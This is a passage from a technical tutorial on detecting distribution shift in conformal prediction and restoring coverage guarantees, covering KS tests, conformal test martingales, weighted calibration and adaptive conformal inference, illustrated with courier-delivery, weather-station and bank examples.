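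The window length determines how quickly a test can respond. Suppose the company tests its latest m deliveries against 1,000 calibration scores, and the scores start to shift by a KS distance of 0.5. At first the window contains mostly old deliveries, which dilute the difference. A window of 100 needs about 30 new deliveries before the expected gap reaches the critical value of 0.142, while a window of 1,000 needs about 120. But if the KS distance is only 0.1, the short window usually misses the shift even when it contains only new deliveries. In the long window, the expected gap reaches its critical value after about 600 new deliveries.

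*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes the same trade-off and lists detectors that use fixed windows and others that adjust the window's length. When the search is limited to recent data, *Sequential Change Detection by Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Divergence* (2020) recommends a window at least as long as the expected detection delay. A company can also run a short and a long window at the same time and divide γ between them.

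Testing after every delivery adds another form of dependence, because successive windows share nearly all their data. If one window passes the test, the next is more likely to pass, so with a constant critical value the chance of a false alarm changes over the first tests. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (2021) corrects for this with time-varying thresholds estimated from a finite reference sample.

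### Betting against exchangeability

Conformal test martingales do not require fixed test dates. A martingale is a gambler's capital in a fair game, where the expected capital after the next round equals the current capital. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) use one in *Retrain or not retrain* to decide when to retrain a model. The procedure works as follows with nonconformity scores.

1. Start with a capital of 1. When a new outcome arrives, compute its score.
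2. Rank the score among all scores so far, including the calibration scores. As before, the p-value is the fraction of scores that are at least as large, but with ties broken at random.
3. Multiply the capital by a betting function of this p-value. The analyst chooses the function before seeing the p-value, and its average over the interval from 0 to 1 must be exactly 1.
4. Raise an alarm if the capital reaches a chosen level c.

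If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, even though they are all computed from one growing pool of scores. The average multiplier is then 1, so the game is fair. If deliveries start to run late, their scores rank high and their p-values are small, so a gambler who bets on small p-values makes money.

Take the betting function 1.5 − p, and suppose the next five p-values are small apart from one.

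| Delivery | p-value | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 3.24 |

Ville's inequality, from 1939, gives the level for the alarm. Under exchangeability,

P(the capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

To see why, imagine a gambler who starts a fair game with a capital of 1 and stops as soon as she has c. No stopping rule can raise her expected capital above 1. If she reached c with probability P, her expected capital would be at least cP, so P is at most 1/c. With c = 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the company checks. The capital of 3.24 is therefore weak evidence. If p-values stayed between 0 and 0.2, the capital would typically reach 20 after nine deliveries.

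The guarantee makes the test slower to detect a shift after a long period without one. With uniform p-values the multiplier averages 1, but a few lucky paths account for that average, and the typical capital shrinks by about 4% per delivery. After 100 deliveries without a shift, about 0.011 is left, and the same shift would take 22 deliveries to detect instead of nine. Vovk and colleagues use a more cautious strategy, the Simple Jumper. It divides the capital among a bet on small p-values, a bet on large ones and no bet, and redistributes 1% of it evenly at every step. Without a shift, this capital still shrinks by a factor of about 50 per thousand cases.

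Some procedures keep restarting the test. In the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, a new gambler enters with a capital of 1 before each case, and the alarm sounds when the gamblers' combined capital reaches c. This guarantees an average of at least c cases before a false alarm. A company with 1,000 deliveries a week could set c = 52,000 and go at least a year on average before a false alarm. It would eventually get one, whereas with a single gambler, Ville's inequality makes it unlikely that a false alarm ever happens.

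*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) presents an algorithm that can provide either kind of control, depending on how much capital each new gambler receives. The algorithm limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm if the starting amounts add up to at most 1, and limits how often false alarms occur if only each individual amount is at most 1. The open-source package in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) includes the Simple Jumper and two other betting strategies, so an analyst doesn't have to program them from scratch.

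Vovk and colleagues tested their procedures on a dataset of wine quality ratings. They trained models on 1,000 white wines, used 1,000 others for calibration, and then presented red wines. The table gives the median number of red wines it took for the capital to reach 100.

| Score | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed residual | 70 | 55 | 156 |
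| Absolute residual | 222 | 88 | 720 |

Signed residuals probably did better because the models' errors on red wines tended to have the same sign. A score based only on each wine's distance from the training data, without using the ratings, needed just 29 wines to detect the shift.

The order of the cases also matters. If the company always enters parcels from the city centre first, the martingale can grow for that reason alone. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new cases in randomly shuffled batches.

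### When the shift becomes normal

The pool of scores in step 2 keeps growing, and after a shift it fills up with shifted scores. New scores then resemble those in the pool, and the capital stops rising. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) calls this test-time contamination. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the problem in a simulation where one class grew from 25% to 75% of cases. A martingale run only on data from after the shift didn't grow at all, because those data were exchangeable among themselves. With 100 earlier cases in the pool, most runs still didn't detect the shift. A larger initial calibration set, such as the 1,000 white wines, makes this failure less likely.

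Slow drift was also hard to detect. When the class frequency rose by five percentage points every 75 cases, the capital behaved much the same whether the drift was harmless or substantially reduced the classifier's accuracy.

A fixed reference prevents the contamination, but the p-values are then no longer independent, as the urn example shows, so multiplying the usual bets would no longer be a fair game. The conditional conformal test martingale handles this by subtracting an allowance for error in the calibration distribution, based on the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. Kuang and Xia point out that this allowance weakens the bets. They instead bet against the urn probabilities, which makes the game fair again, so Ville's inequality applies without an allowance.

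In their simulations, a version that bets on larger or smaller scores reached 80% detection earlier than the conditional martingale in every setting that the older method's developers had used. A second version, which bets on values moving from the centre to both tails, detected symmetric shifts that the conditional martingale almost never found. The worn thermometer's signed residuals shift this way. With absolute residuals, the same wear moves the scores in one direction, so the first version is enough.

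Fixing the reference also limits the power to detect a shift. Kuang and Xia prove that for a given calibration size, no distribution-free procedure can exceed a certain power, however long monitoring lasts. In their own method, the expected gain from a shift shrinks in proportion to (n+1)/(n+t), where n is the number of calibration scores and t is the number of deployment cases. With 1,000 calibration scores, it has halved after about 1,000 deployment cases. By then, a long run of high scores could also come from a calibration set whose scores happened to be low.

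### Tracking the miss rate itself

Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor a loss that the analyst chooses, rather than testing for any change in distribution. For prediction sets, the natural loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so its average is the miss rate.

Their method compares two confidence bounds. The analyst computes an upper bound on the original miss rate from a separate labelled sample. She then updates a lower bound on the deployment miss rate as outcomes arrive, and raises an alarm when

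lower bound in deployment > upper bound at the start + tolerance.

Suppose the upper bound is 12.5% and the company tolerates an increase of five points. It then raises an alarm only once the lower bound on the share of deliveries that miss exceeds 17.5%. This lower bound must be a confidence sequence, which holds at all times simultaneously, unlike the binomial interval for a one-off labelled check. If each bound has an error probability of 2.5%, the chance of ever raising an alarm about a tolerable increase is at most 5%.

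One version of the lower bound stays valid when the miss rate changes over time, but it applies to the average miss rate since monitoring began, so a long period with few misses can delay an alarm about recent ones. The company can also replace the right-hand side with a fixed limit, such as a 12% miss rate. This fits a coverage promise more directly and removes the need for the separate sample.

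In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas applied the method to prediction sets for CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog. The target coverage was 90%, with a tolerance of five percentage points. Of three fog levels, only the heaviest consistently reduced coverage enough for an alarm.

*WATCH* measured how much longer this approach takes than a martingale when a conditional shift is harmful. The table gives the average delay, measured in number of cases, with ordinary conformal prediction sets and zero tolerance. The first two methods had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The restarting versions averaged 20,000 cases between false alarms.

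| Dataset | Martingale | Miss-rate tracking | Restarting martingale | Restarting miss-rate tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115 | 475 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 192 | 608 | 157 | 157 |
| Superconductors | 170 | 813 | 142 | 188 |

Under the stricter control, the martingale raised an alarm three to five times faster than the miss rate did, but the restarting versions were much closer in speed. The martingale is faster partly because it can detect more kinds of change, since it uses the full rank of each score, while the miss rate depends only on whether the score exceeds the threshold. For a company that would act only on lost coverage, the slower miss-rate alarm may be more useful because its meaning is clear.

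### Martingales that allow for covariate shift

*WATCH* also presents a weighted martingale designed not to react to harmless changes. The method ranks each new score among the earlier ones, using the same kind of weights as the weighted KS test in the previous section. If the shift is purely a covariate shift and the weights are correct, the p-values remain uniform and the capital does not tend to grow. As in that test, a rejection points to a conditional shift or to wrong weights.

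The weights come from a classifier that learns to distinguish old inputs from new ones as data arrive. A second martingale monitors only the inputs and determines when the weighting starts. If both martingales raise an alarm, the likely cause is a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct. If only the main martingale does, a conditional shift is more likely.

In an experiment on medical spending, the mix of inputs changed after 500 of 3,000 cases, but coverage stayed at or above its 90% target throughout. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, while the weighted one did not, and its prediction intervals narrowed. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the ordinary martingale reacted quickly when fewer than half the images were slightly brightened. The weighted one raised an alarm only at the strongest level of alteration, with 70% of the images changed.

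The main theorem in earlier versions of *WATCH* contained an error. The p-values are independent only under the extra condition that each new case may depend on which values came before but not on their order. A corrected version includes a counterexample with three observations. The covariate-shift model used in the experiments satisfies the condition, so those results are unaffected. The weights are a harder problem in practice, because the false-alarm limit assumes they are correct and a classifier has to estimate them.

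### Using the KS statistic without an alarm

*DistMatch* (Menadjiev, Seong et al., 2026) uses the KS statistic to choose which past residuals set the next prediction interval. The method is for time series, where errors often alternate between calm and volatile periods. Like adaptive conformal inference, which the next section covers, it keeps adjusting the intervals without first requiring a test to reject.

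1. Cut the calibration residuals into overlapping patches of, say, 100 successive residuals, and pair each patch with the residual that followed it.
2. Find the patch that has the most other patches within a KS statistic of 0.1 or less. Put those in one group and the rest in another.
3. Split each group again in the same way, which produces a tree, until no useful split remains.
4. For a new prediction, send the latest 100 residuals down the tree to the group they resemble. Estimate the interval from the residuals that followed the patches in that group, and add the new residual once it is known.

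The cutoff of 0.1 is not a significance test. Without a shift, the KS statistic between two independent samples of 100 residuals averages about 0.12, so most such pairs would fail to match. Overlapping patches match far more easily, because two patches that start ten steps apart share 90 residuals and their KS statistic cannot exceed 0.1. The groups may therefore reflect closeness in time as well as similar error distributions.

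The experiments used data on electricity use, solar power, wind power and two share prices, with a coverage target of 90%. DistMatch achieved coverage of between 90% and 92% on all five. On solar power, its average interval width was 60, compared with 97 for the next narrowest method that came close to the target. Ordinary split conformal prediction had a width of 168 and coverage of only 86%. On electricity use, DistMatch's width was 0.27, slightly narrower than the 0.28 of SPCI, an earlier method that also reached 90%.

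Menadjiev and colleagues prove a bound on the coverage error that includes the KS distance between the distribution of the next residual and those of the residuals in its group. The proof assumes that dependence fades over time and that similar patches lead to similar next residuals. The second assumption fails if a bridge closes tomorrow after an ordinary week. The bound also contains a term for narrowing the interval, which can be as large as α, so it guarantees much less coverage than was measured.

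## Restoring a guarantee after a shift is found

The right response to a shift depends on what the company knows about it. The table starts with the response that needs the fewest assumptions. Every response keeps the existing model except the fifth, which retrains it.

| What is known | Response | Guarantee regained | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh labelled cases from the new conditions | Recalibrate | Marginal coverage | Collecting labels |
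| Only the distribution of inputs changed | Weight the calibration scores by input | Marginal coverage, if the weights are exact | More variable coverage |
| Only the class frequencies changed | Weight by class, or set a threshold for each class | Marginal coverage, or coverage in every class | Estimating frequencies, or larger sets |
| The shift is no larger than a stated distance | Raise the threshold | Marginal coverage under every such shift | Wider sets, even without a shift |
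| Data from several populations similar to the new one | Retrain so that their scores are alike | None that is exact | Retraining, and some accuracy |
| Outcomes arrive soon after each prediction | Adjust after every outcome | Average coverage over a long run | Some useless sets |
| Some cases are unlike any in the calibration set | Withhold predictions for them | Coverage among answered cases | Unanswered cases |

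### Recalibrating on fresh labels

To recalibrate, the courier company computes scores for n deliveries made after the shift and takes the k-th smallest as its new threshold, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as before. If these deliveries and the next one are exchangeable, the original proof applies. This works for any kind of shift, and the company can keep the same model. If the model has become inaccurate, the intervals will be wide but valid.

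The threshold is finite only if k is at most n, which requires n ≥ 1/α − 1. This means at least 9 labelled cases for α = 0.1 and 99 for α = 0.01. At the minimum, the threshold is the largest score, and its coverage varies a lot between samples. With 9 cases, the chance that true coverage is below 80% is 0.8⁹, or 13%. With 99 cases and a 99% target, there is about the same chance that the error rate exceeds 2%, double the target rate. A few hundred cases are a more sensible minimum for a 90% target.

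The company should collect these cases after the alarm, because the scores that set it off may have been unusual partly by chance. If the alarm was false and those scores were unusually low, a threshold computed from them would be too low for later deliveries.

It also needs separate data to check the result. If it recalibrates on 500 deliveries and then counts how many of the same 500 its intervals cover, the count is always 451, provided there are no ties, even if conditions changed again overnight.

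Choosing among several responses causes a similar problem. Suppose ten candidate methods all have a true coverage of 88%, and the company tests each on the same 200 labelled deliveries. Each method has about a 22% chance of reaching 90% in the test. If the results were independent, there would be a 92% chance that at least one method reached 90% and the company adopted it as valid. Results on the same deliveries are usually correlated, which lowers that chance, but the chosen method's measured coverage still tends to be too high. The company can avoid this bias by choosing the method on one part of the fresh data, setting the threshold on a second and measuring coverage on a third.

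### Weighting the calibration scores

Collecting new labels for recalibration may be too slow or too expensive. If the shift is a pure covariate shift, the old calibration scores are still usable, because cases with the same inputs still have the same distribution of scores. Only the mix of inputs has changed, and Tibshirani and co-authors showed in 2019 how to correct for that by weighting the scores.

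The weight of an input x is the likelihood ratio

v(x) = density of x in deployment / density of x in calibration.

An input that has become three times as common gets weight 3. To see why this works, imagine the n calibration cases and the new case in one pool, without labels to show which is the new one. If there is no shift, each is equally likely to be the new case. Under covariate shift, case i is the new one with probability

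v(Xᵢ) / (sum of v over all n+1 cases),

because exactly one case in the pool came from the deployment distribution, and case i is v(Xᵢ) times as likely to have come from there as from the calibration distribution. The new score is therefore at or below the weighted 1 − α quantile of all n+1 scores with probability at least 1 − α.

The new case's score is unknown, so the method places its weight at infinity, the worst possible position. The threshold is the smallest calibration score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α of the total weight, which includes the new case's weight. The threshold depends on the new case's inputs, so two deliveries on the same day can have different thresholds.

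Suppose the courier company has 100 calibration deliveries, 80 of them short trips and 20 long. Long trips now make up half of all orders. A short trip gets weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a long trip 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the 100 weights add up to 100. These are the ten largest errors:

| Error in minutes | Trip | Weight | Total weight of larger errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Long | 2.5 | 0 |
| 15 | Long | 2.5 | 2.5 |
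| 14 | Long | 2.5 | 5 |
| 13 | Short | 0.625 | 7.5 |
| 12 | Long | 2.5 | 8.125 |
| 11 | Short | 0.625 | 10.625 |
| 10.5 | Long | 2.5 | 11.25 |
| 10 | Short | 0.625 | 13.75 |
| 9.5 | Short | 0.625 | 14.375 |
| 9 | Short | 0.625 | 15 |

The ordinary threshold is 9 minutes, the 91st smallest error. With the new mix of trips, errors above 9 minutes carry 15% of the weight, so coverage has probably fallen to about 85%.

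For a new long trip, the total weight is 102.5, and at most a tenth of it, 10.25, may lie above the threshold. The new trip takes up 2.5 of that, which leaves 7.75 for calibration errors, so the threshold is 13 minutes. For a new short trip, the same calculation leaves 9.44, and the threshold is 12 minutes.

A trip with a weight above 11.1 accounts for more than a tenth of the total weight, so its threshold is infinite. This is inconvenient but correct, because such trips were too rare in the calibration set to support a 90% interval. Leaving out the new case's weight would avoid infinite intervals but lose the guarantee. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* gives an example with ten equally weighted cases, where average coverage would then be 9/11, or 82%, instead of 90%. The difference is negligible in large samples if the weights are not too extreme.

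Weighting also makes coverage less stable. The effective sample size, a common measure of this, is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is 100²/156.25 = 64 here. The company has 100 deliveries, but its threshold varies roughly as much as one based on 64 unweighted deliveries would. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, demonstrated the effect on four public datasets with an 80% target. From one dataset to the next draw of the same data, coverage spread more widely for weighted methods under a shift than for ordinary methods without one.

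The effective sample size is only a rough guide to how much coverage varies, which also depends on which cases get the large weights. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* compares three simulated shifts in which 1,000 calibration cases have an effective size of about 440. At a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is about 1.6 percentage points if the large weights fall on cases with large scores, 1.4 if weights and scores are unrelated, and 1.1 if the large weights fall on cases with small scores. Without weighting, it would be 0.95 points.

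A company can raise the threshold to allow for this spread. In one of the paper's simulations, an analyst with 2,000 calibration cases offered prediction sets with target coverage of 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%. Without an adjustment, at least one of the four fell below its target in 74% of calibration sets. Using a bootstrap to raise the targets, by about two percentage points on average, lowered this to 11%, close to the intended 10%.

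### Estimated weights and poor overlap

In practice, the analyst has to estimate the likelihood ratio, usually by training a classifier to distinguish deployment inputs from calibration inputs. If the two samples are equally large and the classifier gives an input a 75% probability of coming from deployment, its weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. This method needs no outcomes, but the exact guarantee no longer holds because the weights are estimated.

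After rescaling the estimated weights to average 1, the extra loss of coverage is at most half their average absolute error over the calibration distribution. Suppose the company thinks that long trips make up 40% of orders, when the true share is 50%. It then uses weights of 0.75 for short trips and 2 for long ones, instead of 0.625 and 2.5. The average error is 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, so coverage can fall by up to ten percentage points. The actual loss is usually smaller. For example, it is 1.5 points if misses are 15 percentage points more common on long trips than on short ones at the chosen threshold.

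Estimating the weights also makes the safety margin harder to calculate. A bootstrap that resamples the scores but keeps the estimated weights fixed ignores the error in the weights. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* reports a simulation with 500 calibration cases, 125 unlabelled deployment inputs and a 10% target for the risk of under-coverage. The risk was 15.5% with fixed weights and 10.1% when the bootstrap also resampled the inputs and re-estimated the weights each time.

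Poor overlap is a more serious problem. If deployment inputs are common where calibration inputs are rare, a handful of calibration cases carry most of the weight and almost entirely determine the threshold. In the worst cases, the average squared weight is infinite. The same paper simulates such a shift. In theory, halving the typical coverage error under this shift takes about eight times as much data instead of four. Weights cannot represent deployment inputs that never occur in the calibration data.

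*KMM-CP* avoids extreme weights by capping them. It uses kernel mean matching, which chooses weights between zero and the cap to minimize the maximum mean discrepancy (the kernel distance from earlier sections) between the weighted calibration inputs and the deployment inputs. The paper's bound on the coverage error has one term for the remaining mismatch and another that is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective sample size. Raising the cap reduces the first term but increases the second.

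The bound is too loose to certify a threshold, because with an effective size of 64 and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 78 percentage points. The experiments are more encouraging. The 2026 paper reports that, on tests of molecular properties with large covariate shifts, the method cut the coverage gap by more than half compared with existing approaches.

### Testing whether the weights are justified

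The weighted KS test from *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* uses a small labelled deployment sample to check whether weighting is justified.

1. Compute F̂ᵥ(s), the share of the total calibration weight on scores at or below s.
2. Compute Ĝ(s), the ordinary share of the m labelled deployment scores at or below s.
3. Take T = √(nm/(n+m)) × max over s of |F̂ᵥ(s) − Ĝ(s)|.
4. Find the critical value with a multiplier bootstrap. Give every case in both samples a random Gaussian multiplier, use the multipliers to simulate the sampling error of F̂ᵥ − Ĝ, and record its largest absolute value, scaled as in step 3. Repeat many times and take the 95% quantile.

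The usual constant of 1.358 would be too small because the weights add sampling error. When the paper compares the weighted calibration distribution with the true one, the constants for two simulated shifts are 2.03 and 2.34. If the analyst estimated the weights, the bootstrap should re-estimate them in every repetition, for the reason given above.

If the test rejected because the weights were wrong, better weights may solve the problem. But if the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, the company cannot use weighting at all. The test doesn't show which happened. It can also miss harmful changes when the labelled sample is small. The paper is a preprint whose author used AI tools to help develop the proofs. It includes simulations of much of the theory but no trial of this test.

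Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, test directly whether outcomes given inputs have changed. Their score for a case is

V(x, y) = density of y given x in calibration / density of y given x in deployment.

A low value of V means that the outcome is more typical of the new conditions than of the old ones. To estimate V, the analyst uses two classifiers that distinguish old cases from new, one based on inputs and outcomes and the other on inputs alone, and takes the ratio of their likelihood ratios. The analyst trains both classifiers on one part of the data and uses the rest for the test.

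Each of K deployment cases gets its own batch of old cases. The test computes U, the share of the batch's weight on cases with a lower V than the deployment case, with ties broken at random. The weights are the same likelihood ratios of inputs as before. If outcomes given inputs have not changed, U is uniform between 0 and 1, with mean ½. If they have changed, deployment cases tend to have low values of V, and the mean of U is below ½. At γ = 0.05 the test rejects when

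√(12K) × (½ − average U) ≥ 1.645.

With K = 38, the average has to be below about 0.42. The separate batches make the values of U independent but use up many old cases.

Hu and Lei tried the test on simulated data with five inputs, whose means differed between the two samples. The table shows how often the test rejected with batches of 50. In the last column, outcomes had risen by half the standard deviation of the noise.

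| Deployment cases | False rejections, logistic regression | False rejections, random forest | Power, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 22% | 75% |
| 500 | 7% | 42% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 69% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 6% | 100% | 100% |

Logistic regression happened to be the correct model here. The random forest estimated the weights badly. More data made false rejections more frequent because the test could then detect the errors in the weights. With the true weights, the random forest version rejected in only 4% to 6% of trials.

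The choice of classifier also mattered on real data. Hu and Lei split 1,503 NASA measurements of noise from aircraft wings by air speed and tested whether the relationship between noise and the other inputs was the same in both parts. Logistic regression gave median p-values of 0.003 or less, while a neural network gave 0.29 to 0.50. They trusted the neural network because it distinguished the two sets of inputs much better. An analyst should therefore check the classifier on data not used to train it before trusting the test's result, whether or not it rejects.

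The weighted KS test is more directly useful than Hu and Lei's test for a prediction guarantee because it uses only the scores, on which coverage depends. With enough data and accurate estimates, Hu and Lei's test can detect any change in outcomes given inputs, including changes that don't affect coverage, so it is a better choice for deciding whether the model needs retraining.

### Weighting by class, or a threshold for each class

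Under label shift, a case's weight is the frequency of its class in deployment divided by the frequency of that class in calibration. The analyst can estimate the deployment frequencies without labels by solving the equation behind black-box shift detection for them. The pneumonia classifier flagged 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. If it now flags 31% of all patients, prevalence is (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 30%. If prevalence was 10% in the calibration set, patients with pneumonia get weight 0.3/0.1 = 3 and the others get 0.7/0.9 = 0.78.

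The weighted quantile works as before, but the new patient's class is unknown, so the method tries each class in turn. It assigns that class's weight to a score of infinity and includes the class in the prediction set if its score is at or below the resulting threshold. Marginal coverage is exact if the class frequencies are correct and the distribution of inputs within each class has not changed. As with Lipton and colleagues' detector, the frequency estimates are unstable if the classifier barely distinguishes the classes.

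Using a separate threshold for each class avoids the estimation. If the sets cover 90% of patients with pneumonia and 90% of those without it, marginal coverage is 90% at any prevalence. Each class needs at least 9 calibration cases for a 90% target, so a classifier with 1,000 classes needs at least 9,000 cases and preferably far more. The sets also tend to grow, because high coverage on easy classes can no longer make up for low coverage on hard ones. Separate thresholds are usually the safer choice for two or three classes with plenty of data. Neither approach works for a disease that was absent from the calibration data.

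### Sets that allow for a stated distance

A company that expects a shift but doesn't know what kind can choose a threshold high enough for every distribution within some distance of the calibration distribution. The simplest version uses the KS bound. If the KS distance between the score distributions is at most d, raising the target from 1 − α to 1 − α + d restores average coverage of at least 1 − α.

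At the weather station, the 90% interval is ±1.645 °C. Allowing for a KS distance of 0.02 widens it by 6%, a distance of 0.05 by 19%, and a distance of 0.08 by 41%. At 0.10, the interval becomes infinite, because a tenth of the scores could have moved anywhere. The worn thermometer had a KS distance of 0.19, so no finite interval could have allowed for every shift of that size, although ±2.47 °C would have been enough for the one that occurred. The method therefore protects only against shifts with a KS distance smaller than α, which is 0.10 here, and it widens the intervals even when nothing has changed.

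Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe a shift with two numbers. Every score may move by up to ε, and in addition a fraction ρ of the scores may move any distance. The smallest threshold that covers 1 − α under every such shift is

(the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the calibration scores) + ε.

If the courier company expects delays of up to two minutes on all deliveries and arbitrary delays on 3%, it would take the 93% quantile of its errors and add two minutes. When ε = 0, ρ is a limit on the total variation distance. For n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the finite-sample version uses the 952nd smallest score instead of the 901st.

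The allowance ε is useful for small, widespread changes. For the weather station's rounded residuals, a prediction set based on total variation distance alone would be infinite. But rounding moves each score by at most 0.05 °C, so adding 0.05 °C to the threshold is enough. The same reasoning applies to noise in the inputs if the score changes by at most a known amount per unit change in the input.

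The hard part is choosing ε and ρ. Estimating an upper limit from data is rarely practical, because it takes so many fresh labels that the company could recalibrate with them instead. The limits have to come from past shifts or from engineering knowledge, such as a sensor's stated tolerance.

### Reducing the distance between score distributions

An analyst can also try to make the score distributions more alike instead of widening the sets. Xu and colleagues, whose Wasserstein bound appeared earlier, do this during training. Their method first weights the calibration data to reduce the part of the Wasserstein distance that comes from covariate shift. It then trains the model to keep prediction errors small while penalising the distance between the weighted calibration scores and the scores from several other populations. A heavier penalty brings coverage closer to the target but can make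 the predictions less accurate and the sets wider.

In 2025 experiments on six datasets, the regularised method reduced the coverage gap to 3.2 percentage points across different targets. Its prediction sets were on average 37% smaller than those of a method designed for the worst case, but it lacks that method's worst-case guarantee. It depends on the new population resembling those used in training, so a bridge closure that affected none of them would still lower coverage.

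*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* reweights the calibration data without changing the model. It chooses weights to minimise its label-free bound on the average coverage gap, so it needs neither a likelihood ratio nor the assumption of covariate shift. However, the smallest achievable bound may still be large, in which case the weights give no useful guarantee.

### Adjusting after every outcome

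If outcomes arrive soon after the predictions, a company can correct its intervals continuously. Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference for this purpose in 2021. It replaces the fixed miscoverage rate α with a working rate αₜ, which sets the threshold for case t and changes after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which widens the next interval. A covered case raises it by 0.001, so nine covered cases cancel one miss.

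The guarantee needs no assumption about the data. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

number of misses = αT + (α₁ − αₜ at the end)/η.

The working rate cannot fall far below zero, because when it is negative the interval is infinite, so the next case cannot miss and the rate rises. If the rate starts at 0.1, the last term is at most 0.109/0.01 = 10.9. The first 1,000 deliveries therefore include at most 110 misses, however the traffic changes.

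This result can hold for arbitrary data only because it limits the average miss rate and guarantees nothing about a particular case. Suppose all calibration errors were below 20 minutes, and a closed bridge now makes every delivery 25 minutes late. Every finite interval then misses. The working rate soon settles around the point where the threshold becomes infinite, and the company reports about nine infinite intervals for every finite one that misses. Long-run coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but none of the intervals are useful. Adding recent scores to the calibration set prevents this, because the thresholds can then reach 25 minutes.

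A large step size η corrects quickly after a shift but makes the widths fluctuate in stable periods. Correction is also slower when outcomes arrive late, so the method suits couriers and weather stations better than banks. Even when average coverage stays on target, coverage can be poor for one district or during every rush hour.

### Withholding predictions

When some deployment cases have no counterpart in the calibration data, the company can decline to give prediction intervals for them. *KMM-CP* includes a procedure for choosing these cases.

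1. Set the smallest share of deployment cases that must receive a prediction.
2. Choose weights for the calibration cases and selection values between 0 and 1 for the deployment cases at the same time, so that the two weighted groups of inputs match as closely as possible.
3. Keep the deployment cases with high selection values. In practice most values end up near 0 or 1.
4. Compute new calibration weights for the remaining cases only, and use the weighted quantile as before.

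Leaving out unsupported cases makes the weights more even and increases the effective sample size. The coverage claim then applies only to the answered cases, so a company should report what share of cases it left unanswered and which customers were affected.

Withholding predictions because their sets are large is riskier. Suppose a clinic's prediction sets contain the correct diagnosis for 900 of 1,000 patients, and the clinic acts only on the 600 sets that contain a single diagnosis. All 100 misses could be among those 600, which would lower coverage for the patients it acts on to 83%. The clinic can avoid this by fixing a selection rule based on the inputs in advance, applying the same rule to the calibration cases, and computing the threshold from the cases that pass.

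### From alarm to response

The courier company has 1,000 calibration scores, a threshold of 9 minutes and a 90% target. It handles about 1,000 deliveries a week. On Monday it runs a KS test to compare trip distances in 200 new orders with those in the calibration set. The statistic is 0.31, well above the critical value of 0.126 at γ = 0.01. Long trips have risen from 20% to about half of all orders.

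The company doesn't yet know whether coverage has fallen, so it records the outcomes of the next 300 deliveries. Of these, 48 miss their prediction intervals, a rate of 16% with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 21%, so the old threshold is too low.

Recalibration is the best permanent solution, because labels arrive within hours and it works for any kind of shift. But collecting 1,000 fresh scores will take another week. In the meantime, the company considers weighting short trips by 0.625 and long trips by 2.5, which gives an effective sample size of 640. It runs the weighted KS test on the 300 labelled deliveries. The largest gap is 0.05, below the bootstrap critical value of about 0.10. This doesn't show that the weights are right, but it gives no evidence against them, and the old threshold is known to be too low. The company therefore switches to the weighted thresholds, 12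 minutes for short trips and 13 for long ones, and tells its customers that these intervals are provisional.

After 1,000 more deliveries, the company sets a new threshold at the 901st smallest of their scores, 12.5 minutes. It then checks the threshold on the next 500 deliveries, which played no part in any earlier decision. Of these, 54 are misses, a rate of 10.8% with a confidence interval from about 8% to 14%. This is compatible with the target, so the company keeps the threshold and uses the 1,000 new scores as the reference for future KS tests.

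If the weighted test had rejected with a gap of 0.25, perhaps because a bridge had closed as well, the company would not have used the weights. It could have set a provisional threshold from the next 100 deliveries, accepting that coverage might be a few percentage points off, and replaced that threshold once it had data from 1,000.

A bank that detected a similar shift in its loan applicants would have to wait years for outcomes. Until then, it could weight its old calibration scores but could not test the weights on new borrowers. It could claim 90% coverage only on the assumption that the weights are accurate and that applicants with the same inputs still default as often as before. For applicants unlike any in its records, it would do better to withhold the prediction and send the file to a loan officer.
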